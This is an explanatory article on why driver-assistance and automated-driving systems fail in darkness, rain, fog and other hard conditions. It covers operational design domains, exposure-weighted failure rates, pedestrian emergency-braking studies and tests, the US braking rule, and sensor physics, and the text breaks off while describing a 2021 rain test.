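# Why driver-assistance systems fail in hard conditions: the operational design domain and its edges

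## What an operational design domain is, and how averages hide hard conditions

Driver-assistance systems brake, steer or control speed while a human remains responsible for driving. Examples include adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision. Manufacturers build and rate most of these systems in nominal conditions, meaning a dry road, daylight, clean sensors and a clearly visible target. Many perform much worse in darkness, rain, fog, glare or roadworks. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is its engineers' statement of the conditions in which they designed it to work. Driverless taxis also have an ODD, and it matters more for them because nobody is behind the wheel to compensate when the system operates outside it.

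Some limits come from sensing and some from the vehicle itself. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, a guide to safety assurance for road vehicles, gives an example of each. A camera may work poorly when bright sunlight strikes it at an oblique angle. Water or ice on the road can lengthen the stopping distance so much that even perfect detection may come too late.

### The definition and what goes into it

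The usual definition of the ODD comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers mostly cite as J3016. It is published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles and aircraft. The standard defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The standard's examples are quite narrow. One is a driverless vehicle that stays on a military base, runs only in daylight and never exceeds 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day along one prescribed route between a sea port and a distribution centre 30 miles away.

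Several bodies have published checklists of what an ODD should cover. The standard PAS 1883, as Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* summarises it, sorts the attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements (chiefly other traffic). Hawkins describes a longer scheme from the University of Waterloo, which has a separate heading for animals, and a list by Koopman and Fratrik, which adds traffic laws, social norms and how current the map data is. An international standard, *Road Vehicles*, sets a common format, mainly for systems that drive without supervision.

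A short ODD for an invented motorway feature might read:

> The system is designed to operate on divided motorways with visible lane markings and no roadworks, at speeds up to 110 km/h. It is limited to daylight and to dry weather or rain of at most 2.5 mm an hour. The carriageway must carry only motor traffic, with no pedestrians or cyclists.

According to SAE International, a feature has a single ODD with many variables, and it will operate as designed only when all of them meet the design criteria. A bright, dry afternoon is therefore outside this domain if there are cones across one lane. A domain exit is the moment when actual conditions stop matching the statement.

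In practice, the edge of the domain is blurrier than its written definition suggests. The definition may set a limit of 2.5 mm of rain an hour, but a car has no rain gauge and has to infer the figure from a windscreen sensor or camera images. Conditions can also change briefly. SAE International gives the example of a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines and meets a short stretch where they have worn away. The system can bridge the gap by using a digital map or following the car in front, so this need not count as leaving the domain, though it does if the lines stay missing for longer.

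Engineers must judge how much detail to include in an ODD. Hawkins warns that a very detailed description becomes too large to work with, while a condition that the engineers leave out may also go untested, because they use the ODD to choose test environments and to check whether their training data cover enough conditions. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail wherever experience shows that a sensor is sensitive, for instance to particular kinds of light.

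Regulators have begun to ask for these statements. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users (law firm Sidley Austin, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The draft set no numerical performance thresholds.

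### Who has to notice a domain exit

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to how the system and the human divide the driving. The levels apply to features, not whole cars, so one vehicle may offer a Level 2 highway feature and a Level 4 parking feature.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The driver watches the road, responds to whatever the system misses, and decides whether conditions suit the system. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must stay ready to answer a takeover request, an alert telling them to resume control. At Level 4, the system does all the driving inside its domain and also handles the fallback, which is the response when it cannot carry on, so everyone on board is a passenger. Only Level 5 has no ODD limits, though even a Level 5 vehicle may pull over and wait out a white-out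 snowstorm.

This division of work determines who must notice when the vehicle is leaving its domain. According to SAE International, Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor and enforce their own limits and refuse to engage outside them. A Level 4 vehicle that is about to leave its domain must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The taxonomy doesn't require a Level 2 system to do either, so the driver has to notice if the rain gets heavier or the lane markings disappear, and take over.

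European and other regulators that apply UN vehicle rules ask for somewhat more. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a Level 2 system to "aim to detect" its boundaries. UNECE reserves "aim to" for things a system should generally do but may not always manage. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. The manufacturer must also list every declared boundary that the system cannot detect, and justify to the approval authority why this does not make the system unsafe.

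The driver is still the only one who can detect some boundaries of the operational design domain, and remains responsible throughout. UNECE notes that the better a system works, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less closely they supervise it. Thousands of uneventful miles in good weather prepare drivers poorly to notice a stretch of road where the system needs help.

SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking (AEB) out of its taxonomy because AEB intervenes only for a moment and does not take over any part of the driving on a sustained basis. A car with only AEB is at Level 0. Strictly speaking, AEB therefore has no operational design domain, but the term can naturally be extended to it because its makers also design it for certain speeds, light levels and kinds of target, and not for others.

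### Three failures that are easy to confuse

A system may do badly in hard conditions for any of three reasons, and each needs a different repair. The reason people often give is that the system "left its domain".

A system can perform poorly even when the road, speed, weather and light are all within its stated domain. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) documents an example in BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford permitted hands-free driving at up to 80 mph on certain mapped highways, but it designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles (those the sensors had never registered as moving) at speeds above 65 mph. It did so because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind.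 Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver could therefore be hands-free on an approved road, within the permitted speed, while the cruise control would not brake for a stopped car. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

The NTSB investigated two fatal nighttime crashes of this type from early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. The Fords hit stationary vehicles at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, and the investigators found no record that the driver or the system braked before either crash. Automatic emergency braking was not a reliable backup either. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary target under these conditions.

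The NTSB listed the drivers' behavior first among the causes, citing distraction in San Antonio and alcohol together with probable phone use in Philadelphia. In San Antonio, it also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor. The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the NTSB criticised Ford for allowing hands-free driving in such zones at all, in effect for defining the operational design domain too broadly.

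Drivers sometimes use a system outside its domain, by engaging it or leaving it engaged where its makers never meant it to work. A driver might switch on a fair-weather motorway feature on a wet country road. It may well work for miles, which encourages the driver to do it again. An accident there is weak evidence about the system's quality inside its domain and better evidence about the barriers to misuse. Those barriers vary even within one product. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on mapped highways, while its hands-on mode has no restriction on road type.

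A drive can begin inside the operational design domain and leave it when conditions change, without the system or the driver noticing. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) examines this state in automated vehicles. The car may go on driving normally, but it is no longer guaranteed to stop safely if something breaks, so the outcome of a fault "could be a matter of luck". Near a boundary, a vehicle might cross in and out many times without detecting it.

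Fraunhofer asks that a system continuously compare actual conditions with its ODD and have a fallback ready for each way it could leave the ODD. The comparison depends on sensors that the same conditions may have impaired. Fog that hides a pedestrian from a camera can also prevent the system from measuring how thick the fog is. Engineers use the term "degradation detection" for the function that detects when a system's own sensing has become unreliable.

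The categories overlap in real crashes. An unnoticed exit leads directly to use outside the domain, which is misuse only if someone knew, or could reasonably have known, that the conditions had changed. But each category needs a different fix. Poor performance inside the domain calls for better sensing or a narrower domain, misuse for restrictions on when the feature will switch on, and missed exits for better monitoring. Hawkins likewise asks manufacturers for separate evidence that the vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. A good result on one of these is very little evidence about the other two.

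### Why a declared domain does not prove capability

An ODD describes the conditions in which a manufacturer intends a system to work. SAE International treats automation levels as statements of intent too. Manufacturers assign them, and there is no complete set of tests to verify them. A feature designed for Level 5 is still Level 5 even if it meets a road it cannot handle. The label "Level 4, city centre, day and night" therefore describes what the system is supposed to do, but finding out how often it does this properly at night requires measurement.

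A declared ODD can be narrower or broader than the conditions a system can handle. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may limit an ODD for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, so a system may be capable of more than its ODD allows. An ODD that is too broad is more dangerous, and systems that learn from data are especially prone to this error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the ODD as a region of the real world, and the model that engineers build as an approximation of that region that leaves parts of it without adequate coverage. Suppose that an ODD includes "night", but nearly all the night images in the training data come from lit city streets. An unlit rural road at night is then inside the ODD but largely outside what the model was trained on.

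Better documentation can only partly close this gap. Engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write a full specification of the task, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out in a study of aircraft that land by camera. An ODD sets boundaries on things like weather and road type, but a learned component's limits depend on the range and distribution of its data, and the two do not always match. A monitor that checks only the ODD boundaries can report no problem while the component is processing images unlike any in its training set. Testing cannot cover everything either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the premise that no one can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and calls instead for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the design.

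Where the evidence for part of the domain is too thin, Hawkins proposes restricting the domain further. To do that, a manufacturer has to know which part is weak, and a single overall failure rate does not show this.

### Exposure and the overall failure rate

Exposure is the share of driving that takes place in a given condition. If the conditions do not overlap and together cover all driving, the overall failure rate is the sum, over conditions, of exposure times failure rate:

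F = e₁r₁ + e₂r₂ + … + eₙrₙ

Here eᵢ is the share of miles driven in condition i, and rᵢ is the number of failures per mile in that condition. The tester can count anything as a failure, such as a missed obstacle or a needless emergency stop, as long as the definition stays the same across conditions.

Suppose a driver-assistance system drives 98% of its miles in easy conditions, where it fails once per 100,000 miles, and the other 2% in hard conditions, where it fails once per 1,000 miles.

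| Condition | Share of miles | Failure rate | Failures in a million miles of mixed driving | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 1 per 100,000 miles | 9.8 | 33% |
| Hard | 2% | 1 per 1,000 miles | 20.0 | 67% |
| All driving | 100% | about 1 per 33,600 miles | 29.8 | 100% |

Hard conditions make up 2% of the driving but account for two thirds of the failures. As a result, the average of one failure per 33,600 miles is about three times the rate in easy conditions and less than a thirtieth of the rate in hard conditions.

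Engineering effort can therefore prevent more failures when it targets hard conditions. Halving the easy rate removes 4.9 failures per million miles, a cut of 16%, while halving the hard rate removes 10, a cut of 34%. Even eliminating all failures in easy conditions would prevent only 9.8, slightly less than halving the hard rate. Cutting one condition's failure rate by a given percentage reduces total failures in proportion to that condition's share of failures, which can be very different from its share of miles. With a 98 to 2 split of miles, hard conditions produce most of the failures once their failure rate is more than 49 times the easy rate, and in this example it is 100 times.

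Ordinary driving is also a slow way to find the problem. A tester who covers 10,000 miles of mixed roads drives only about 200 of them in hard conditions. If failures occur independently, the tester has roughly a 74% chance of seeing no failures at all, and only an 18% chance of seeing one in hard conditions. A test confined to easy conditions would measure one failure per 100,000 miles and miss the higher failure rate in hard conditions entirely.

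Drivers also differ in how often they face hard conditions. Someone who works nights in a rainy region might do 10% of their driving in them. The same car with the same software would fail about once per 9,200 miles. Two fleets with identical systems can therefore report very different average failure rates, and a fleet with a worse system can look safer if it mostly drives in sunshine.

Each category in the formula is also an average, so it can hide differences too. "Hard" might combine daytime drizzle, which the system handles well, with heavy rain on an unlit road, which it hardly handles at all. The categories have to be narrow enough to separate conditions in which the system behaves differently, but narrower categories leave fewer miles in each for estimating a rate. A simple count of errors also gives a needless stop the same weight as a missed pedestrian.

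A manufacturer could instead take the hard 2% out of the domain. If the system or the driver recognised every such mile and the system stopped driving there, its failures would fall from 29.8 to 9.8 per million miles of travel. If they recognised only half of those miles, 10 of the hard failures would remain and the total would be 19.8, the same as if the hard failure rate were halved. Somebody still has to drive the miles that the system gives up, or wait for the weather to clear, and the system's figures exclude a human driver's mistakes in rain and darkness.

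## Emergency braking for pedestrians at night

Many automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems detect people as well as vehicles. In the United States, three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so how many pedestrians these systems can save depends heavily on how well they work in the dark.

### The 2022 crash study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, compared the crash records of cars with and without pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB). IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino examined nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020, according to the institute's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022). She chose models on which pedestrian AEB was optional, which let her compare otherwise identical cars.

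Buyers who pay for a safety option may drive more carefully than other buyers, or in different places. Cicchino's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* adjusts for driver age, gender and other demographic factors, and for headlight quality. It also measures the system's effect in two ways. The first is a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events, on pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year. The second, quasi-induced exposure, uses a type of crash that the system cannot affect as a stand-in for how much and how riskily people drive. For example, if cars without the system have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 crashes of the unaffected type, and cars with it have 70, the estimated reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash is 30%, even if one group drives twice as far as the other.

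The two methods gave similar results. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% fewer that caused injury. Cicchino also had details of the light, the speed limit and the car's movement for nearly 650 of the crashes, and the benefit varied widely across these conditions.

| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
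| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial light | 33% lower |
| Night, no street lighting | no difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | no difference |
| Car turning | no difference |

These systems did work at night under street lights, about as well as by day. The benefit disappeared on unlit roads.

"No difference" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads. If the system cut crashes by about 32% in the light and not at all on unlit roads, an overall cut of 27% implies that roughly one crash in six, or some 110 of the 650, happened on unlit roads. If those 110 were split evenly between cars with and without the system, and both groups drove equally far, the best estimate would be no effect, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31% fewer crashes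 to 45% more. Data of that size make it unlikely that the system halved the risk on unlit roads, but they are compatible with a cut of 10% or 20%, or with no effect. The abstract's wording, "there was not evidence that the system was effective" in these conditions, allows for this uncertainty.

The results for darkness and high speed may also partly reflect the same crashes, since many unlit roads are fast rural ones. Speed itself makes crashes harder to avoid, because a car needs about four times as much distance to brake to a stop from 50 mph as from 25 mph. Crash counts also miss some benefits of braking. Slowing from 40 mph to 20 mph before hitting someone may save that person's life, but the collision still counts as a crash.

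### Night tests on a track

Track tests can separate the effect of darkness from the effects of speed and drivers' habits. IIHS repeated its daytime pedestrian test on eight small SUVs from model years 2019 to 2022, but in full darkness on a covered track. Excluding one car that used only radar, performance typically fell one grade with high beams, from superior (the highest) to advanced, and two grades with low beams, to basic.

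No single piece of hardware explained which cars did best. The radar-only Volkswagen Taos scored about the same in the dark as in daylight, since radar does not need light, but it was the worst performer in daylight. The two best cars at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with both sensors did no better than two cars that had only cameras. Headlight ratings did not reliably predict performance either. On low beams, the Toyota C-HR outperformed every other car even when fitted with headlights that IIHS rated poor.

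IIHS then turned the experiment into a public rating. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (August 2022) gave results for 23 midsize cars, midsize SUVs and small pickups. The testers kept the surrounding light below 1 lux, about the brightness of a full moon. In one scenario, an adult dummy crossed the road while the car approached at 12 or 25 mph. In the other, the dummy represented an adult walking along the edge of the lane, and the car approached at 25 or 37 mph. Each car made five runs at each speed on dry pavement, with separate trials for high and low beams, and scored points for how much it slowed down.

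Four vehicles earned a superior rating, seven advanced and eight basic, and four earned no credit. In daylight, 19 of the 23 had earned superior or advanced ratings, compared with 11 at night. The cars that earned no credit slowed little or not at all in several of the scenarios. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every scenario at every speed with both low and high beams, while another Nissan, the Altima, earned no credit. Darkness does not explain three of the basic ratings, which went to radar-only Volkswagens that IIHS scored from their daylight runs.

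Except for the light, the conditions in these rating tests are nominal, with dry pavement, an adult-sized dummy and speeds of no more than 37 mph. The European programme Euro NCAP also tests pedestrian braking in darkness.

### Reflective clothing

Spivey (2024), in research for IIHS, tested whether the reflective clothing often recommended to pedestrians at night helps AEB as it helps human drivers. Three 2023 cars, a Mazda CX-5, a Honda CR-V and a Subaru Forester, each drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore plain black, white, black with a retroreflective jacket, or black with retroreflective strips. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, in this case the headlights. The strips marked the moving parts of the body, a "biological motion" pattern that helps human drivers quickly recognise a person walking. Light towers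 set the crosswalk's average illumination at 0, 10 or 20 lux.

IIHS reported that the Mazda hit the mannequin in 88% of its runs and the Honda in 84%. The Subaru stopped in all runs but one, according to Claims Journal's report *IIHS* (2025). The report's main warning was that clothing that makes people stand out to human drivers may hide them from an automated system. One plausible explanation is that a camera system learns what pedestrians usually look like, but here it receives a few disconnected bright shapes instead of a human outline.

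The motoring association AAA found a similar spread when it dressed its test dummies in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's report *AAA*. Both sets of tests involved only a few cars, so they cannot show how common the problem is. But road workers and breakdown crews are among the people most likely to wear such clothing, and they spend much of their time close to moving traffic. The clothing still helps human drivers see them, so the sensible remedy is to add reflective outfits to the tests and the training data.

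### How far night performance has improved

AAA's tests show the largest improvement. In 2019, the association called pedestrian AEB "completely ineffective at night", and none of its night runs ended with the car avoiding the dummy. In 2025, cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night runs. WTOP's *Technology in newer cars is making it a lot safer* (2025) reports that the 2025 test used four vehicles, driven at 25 mph on a closed course toward an adult dummy crossing their path. The 2025 Toyota Camry avoided every night collision, according to Carscoops. If all four cars made the same number of runs, the other three together avoided only about 47%. Four cars tested at one speed are too small a sample to judge the average new car, but the Camry's result shows that a mass-market car can pass every run of this test.

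The IIHS ratings suggest the same trend. Since 2024, IIHS has combined its day and night tests into one pedestrian rating, according to *Front crash prevention*. The two adult scenarios now take place only in the dark, while a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars in daylight. For 2026, a car needs a good pedestrian rating, the highest available, to win the institute's top award, and IIHS (2026) listed 45 winners in March. The Ford Explorer and Volkswagen Atlas, which both earned only basic night ratings in 2022, now qualify for the second-tier award, which requires at least an acceptable pedestrian rating. The Mazda CX-5, redesigned for 2026, earned a good rating, according to *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*. But the published scenarios do not vary the dummy's clothing, so that rating does not show whether the new CX-5 responds better than the 2023 car to pedestrians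 in reflective clothing.

Cars with good ratings can still hit the test dummy. Among several electric models with good ratings, only the Teslas avoided it in every test, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs*. The others hit it in some runs after slowing considerably. In a separate AAA test, a Tesla knocked off a dummy's leg.

Progress has also been slower in work vehicles. In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first ratings of pedestrian braking in cargo vans and heavy pickups. Of 11 models, two were rated good, three acceptable, four marginal and two poor. The two rated poor had no automatic braking. The marginal systems failed to slow enough in most of the night trials, and some vehicles did substantially worse on low beams than on high beams.

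Several of these vehicles had more trouble with a child dummy in daylight than with an adult dummy at night. IIHS suspects the cause is the combination of a short dummy, a tall front end and sensors near the rearview mirror. In some runs the system detected the child dummy at a distance and then lost it as the vehicle came closer.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has tested model year 2025 vehicles for its rating programme. Preliminary results show that current systems still have difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026). Together, the tests show that night braking at city speeds has gone from almost useless to good in the best cars, but varies widely between models. It is harder to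 establish how many deaths this prevents, because the newest cars in Cicchino's study date from model year 2020, before most of the improvement. Cars of that age will stay on the road for many years.

### Weighting failures by harm

The formula for the overall failure rate counts every failure equally. To measure harm, each term needs one more factor:

H = e₁r₁h₁ + e₂r₂h₂ + … + eₙrₙhₙ

Here hᵢ is the average harm that a failure causes in condition i, such as deaths per crash. A condition can matter a great deal because it is common, because the system often fails in it, or because failures in it are severe.

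Pedestrian deaths show how large the last factor can be. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety* puts the number of pedestrians who died on US roads in 2024 at 7,080, with more than 71,000 injured. About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths occur at night. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). How many of these deaths could a system prevent if it worked only in the light? The answer depends on several assumptions:

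1. The shares from earlier years still hold for 2024, and unlit roads account for exactly one third of the deaths.
2. No vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2024 had the system, and in the comparison every one of them has it.
3. Where the system works, it prevents 32% of deaths, the same as the cut in crashes that Cicchino measured in daylight.
4. The 32% applies at every speed, in turns, and to every type of vehicle.
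5. Drivers do not become less careful because they have the system.

| Condition | Share of deaths | Deaths in 2024 | Deaths prevented if the system works there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 25% | 1,770 | 570 |
| Night, with street lighting | 42% | 2,950 | 940 |
| Night, unlit | 33% | 2,360 | 760 |
| All | 100% | 7,080 | 2,270 |

A system that worked only in daylight would prevent about 570 pedestrian deaths a year. Even if it never failed in daylight, it could prevent at most 1,770, a quarter of the total. A system that also worked under street lights, as the cars in the 2022 study did, would prevent about 1,510.

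The true figures are probably much lower. Many cars already had some form of the system in 2024, and the fourth assumption contradicts the crash study, which found no benefit on fast roads or in turns. If half of the deaths in lit conditions involved a fast road or a turning car, the 1,510 figure would fall to about 755. NHTSA estimated that its automatic braking rule, which also covers crashes between vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year. The table is more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting totals.

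On these assumptions, a system that does nothing on unlit roads cuts crashes by 27% but deaths by only 21%. Deaths fall by less because unlit roads account for roughly a sixth of the crashes, by the earlier estimate, but a third of the deaths. A pedestrian crash on an unlit road is about two and a half times as likely to be fatal as one in the light. An average over crashes therefore overstates how many lives the system saves.

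Based on the same numbers, further work would help most on unlit roads. Making the system as effective there as it is in daylight would save another 760 people a year. To save as many in lit conditions, engineers would have to raise its effectiveness from 32% to 48%. The first task may be easier, since the best cars have already braked for pedestrians in the dark in track tests.

### Is a daytime system good enough?

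It would have been a mistake to hold back the early systems until they worked in the dark, because a system that works only by day still saves lives. Even a few hundred deaths prevented a year is a large number for one piece of equipment, and the 30% cut in injury crashes would spare many more people from being hurt. On an unlit road, a driver who has the system but does not rely on it is no worse off than one without it. Drivers are less likely to rely on AEB than on a system that steers for hours at a time, because most of them rarely experience an emergency stop.

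The reply supports fitting the early systems, but not leaving them unimproved. Before 2022, IIHS rated pedestrian AEB only in daylight, and half of the systems it tested earned the top grade. Buyers could not tell which of these cars would also brake at night, and manufacturers had less reason to improve those that wouldn't. Cicchino concluded that pedestrian AEB must work well in the dark and at high speed to reduce deaths meaningfully. She also recommended better headlights and changes to roads, which help whether or not a car has the system.

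### The US rule on braking in the dark

IIHS petitioned regulators in March 2022 to require pedestrian braking that works in darkness. NHTSA adopted such a requirement in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The standard, FMVSS 127, covers new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when it detects a pedestrian.

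The federal standard is harder to meet than the IIHS rating. IIHS tests only up to 37 mph and gives partial credit for slowing down, whereas the federal standard requires cars to avoid the collision in its test scenarios. But its pedestrian requirement ends at 45 mph, below the 50 mph speed limits at which Cicchino found no benefit. A car traveling at 55 mph could fail to brake for someone crossing a dark highway and still comply with the standard.

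The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. That November, NHTSA granted parts of the petitions and clarified some requirements, but left the rule largely unchanged. The group's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. In January 2025, the group asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request.

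The complaint about frustrated drivers reflects a trade-off. A system that brakes on weaker evidence will brake for more pedestrians in the dark, but it will also brake more often when there is no hazard. Ford limited BlueCruise's braking for stationary vehicles because of this risk. A rule that tests only whether a car stops for a dummy would encourage carmakers to accept too many false alarms.

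On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and set procedures to check that a car detects a malfunction in its braking system and alerts the driver. NHTSA asked the public for data on whether the standard is practicable and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

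Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary, since the 2024 rule already gave carmakers more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The 90% figure is weak support, because "some form" can mean very little. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that under a voluntary pledge 20 carmakers made in 2016, a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph. The pledge concerned collisions with other vehicles, so a car can meet it without detecting pedestrians by day or at night.

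The track results give each side some support. Several ordinary cars stop reliably for an adult dummy in the dark at 25 mph, and the Pathfinder did so at 37 mph four years ago, so it is hard to argue that night braking is beyond the industry. But the rule requires every new model to do this at higher speeds, and NHTSA's tests of 2025 cars suggest that many would fail today. NHTSA has proposed moving the whole deadline, though it could instead keep the 2029 date for the lower speeds and allow more time for the higher ones. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency adopts the change.

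## Rain, dirt and damaged sensors

Darkness mainly affects cameras, but weather and wear can affect every sensor on a car. Raindrops scatter signals in the air, dirt blocks them at the sensor's cover, and a badly repaired bumper can absorb them before they leave the car. How much this matters depends on how each sensor works and whether the system detects the problem.

### How cameras, radars and lidars measure a scene

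A camera is a passive sensor that records reflected light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Software then searches the image for lane lines, vehicles and people. The image contains colour and fine detail but no direct measurement of distance, so the software has to estimate distance from clues such as an object's apparent size, or by comparing the views of two cameras.

Radar and lidar send out a signal and time its echo. If the echo returns after a time t, the distance to the object is

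d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. The signal travels out and back, hence the division by two. An echo from a car 50 metres ahead arrives after a third of a microsecond.

Car radar uses radio waves, mostly at 24 or 77 GHz (wavelengths of about 12.5 and 3.9 mm). It measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, which raises the frequency of an approaching object's echo by 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. A car closing at 20 metres per second shifts a 77 GHz signal by about 10 kHz. Radar captures little detail, however. It cannot detect markings on a flat road, as AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) points out, so lane-keeping systems depend on cameras. Signs and bridges also return strong echoes, which is why Ford's BlueCruise ignored some stationary objects at high speed.

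Lidar works like radar but uses laser light, usually in the near infrared. It scans the scene and produces a "point cloud", a set of 3D points that typically locates surfaces to within a few centimetres.

| Condition | Camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Less light, so more noise and blur | No effect | Almost no effect |
| Glare | Bright light can swamp part of the image | No effect | Sunlight adds background noise |
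| Fog | Lower contrast | Very little effect | Weaker echoes, plus false ones from droplets |
| Rain | Drops blur the view, on the glass and in the air | Heavy rain or a film of water weakens echoes | Weaker echoes, plus false ones from drops |
| Dirt on the cover | Hides or blurs part of the image | Little effect if thin and dry | Blocks or scatters the beam |

Fog affects each sensor differently. Meteorologists define visibility, roughly, as the distance over which the air weakens a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast in a camera image (the square root of 0.05 is about 0.22). A lidar pulse has to cover the 50 metres twice, so its echo has only about 5% of its usual strength. Fog hardly weakens a radar signal, because the wavelength is hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet. Heavy rain does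 weaken the signal of a 77 GHz radar, because raindrops are a millimetre or more across, much closer to its wavelength.

Radar also tolerates partial blockage well. The echo from an object weakens with the fourth power of its distance, so a radar that loses half of the returning signal loses only 16% of its maximum range. If a dirty cover lets a quarter of the power through in each direction, a sixteenth of the echo remains, and the range falls by half.

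Dirt on a sensor's cover weakens the signal from every object equally, while fog and rain weaken signals from distant objects most. A driver can wipe a windscreen, but most radars sit behind a bumper or grille, where grime can collect out of sight.

### When combining sensors helps

Engineers often combine several sensors, a technique called sensor fusion, in the hope that one will detect what another misses. This helps less if the sensors tend to fail at the same time.

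Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a stopped car 0.1% of the time in easy conditions and 20% of the time in hard ones, and that hard conditions make up 2% of driving. Each sensor then misses about 0.5% of stopped cars overall. Because these misses are concentrated in the same hard conditions, both sensors miss the same car about once in 1,250 times. That is about 32 times as often as if their misses were unrelated, when both would miss it about once in 40,000 times.

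Suppose instead that the radar misses only 1% of stopped cars in the conditions where the camera fails. Both sensors then miss the same car about once in 24,000 times, even though the camera has not improved. A second camera behind the same wet windscreen would help much less, because the same water would blur both images.

These figures assume that the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces unnecessary braking, but the system then misses an obstacle whenever either sensor does. In the hard conditions of the second example, it would miss about 21% of stopped cars, slightly more than the camera alone. Designers who add a second sensor therefore have to balance preventing missed obstacles against preventing false alarms. Tesla removed radar from its cars and relies on cameras.

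Fusion can also spread an error from one sensor to another. If a camera is mounted at a slightly wrong angle, the system may place an object in the wrong lane even though the radar measured its position correctly.

### AAA's rain test

In December 2020, AAA tested how water on the windscreen alone affects driver assistance, and published the results in 2021. It used four 2020 models: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. A pump in the cargo area sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at a middle setting. The tests took place in daylight on dry asphalt.

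In the braking test, each car drove at 25 or 35 mph towards a stationary soft dummy car in the lane. The driver did nothing before the impact. The testers planned four runs for each car, speed and condition, but stopped after two if both ended in a substantial impact. They left the Volkswagen out of the braking results after learning that its emergency braking used only radar, which the spray did not reach.

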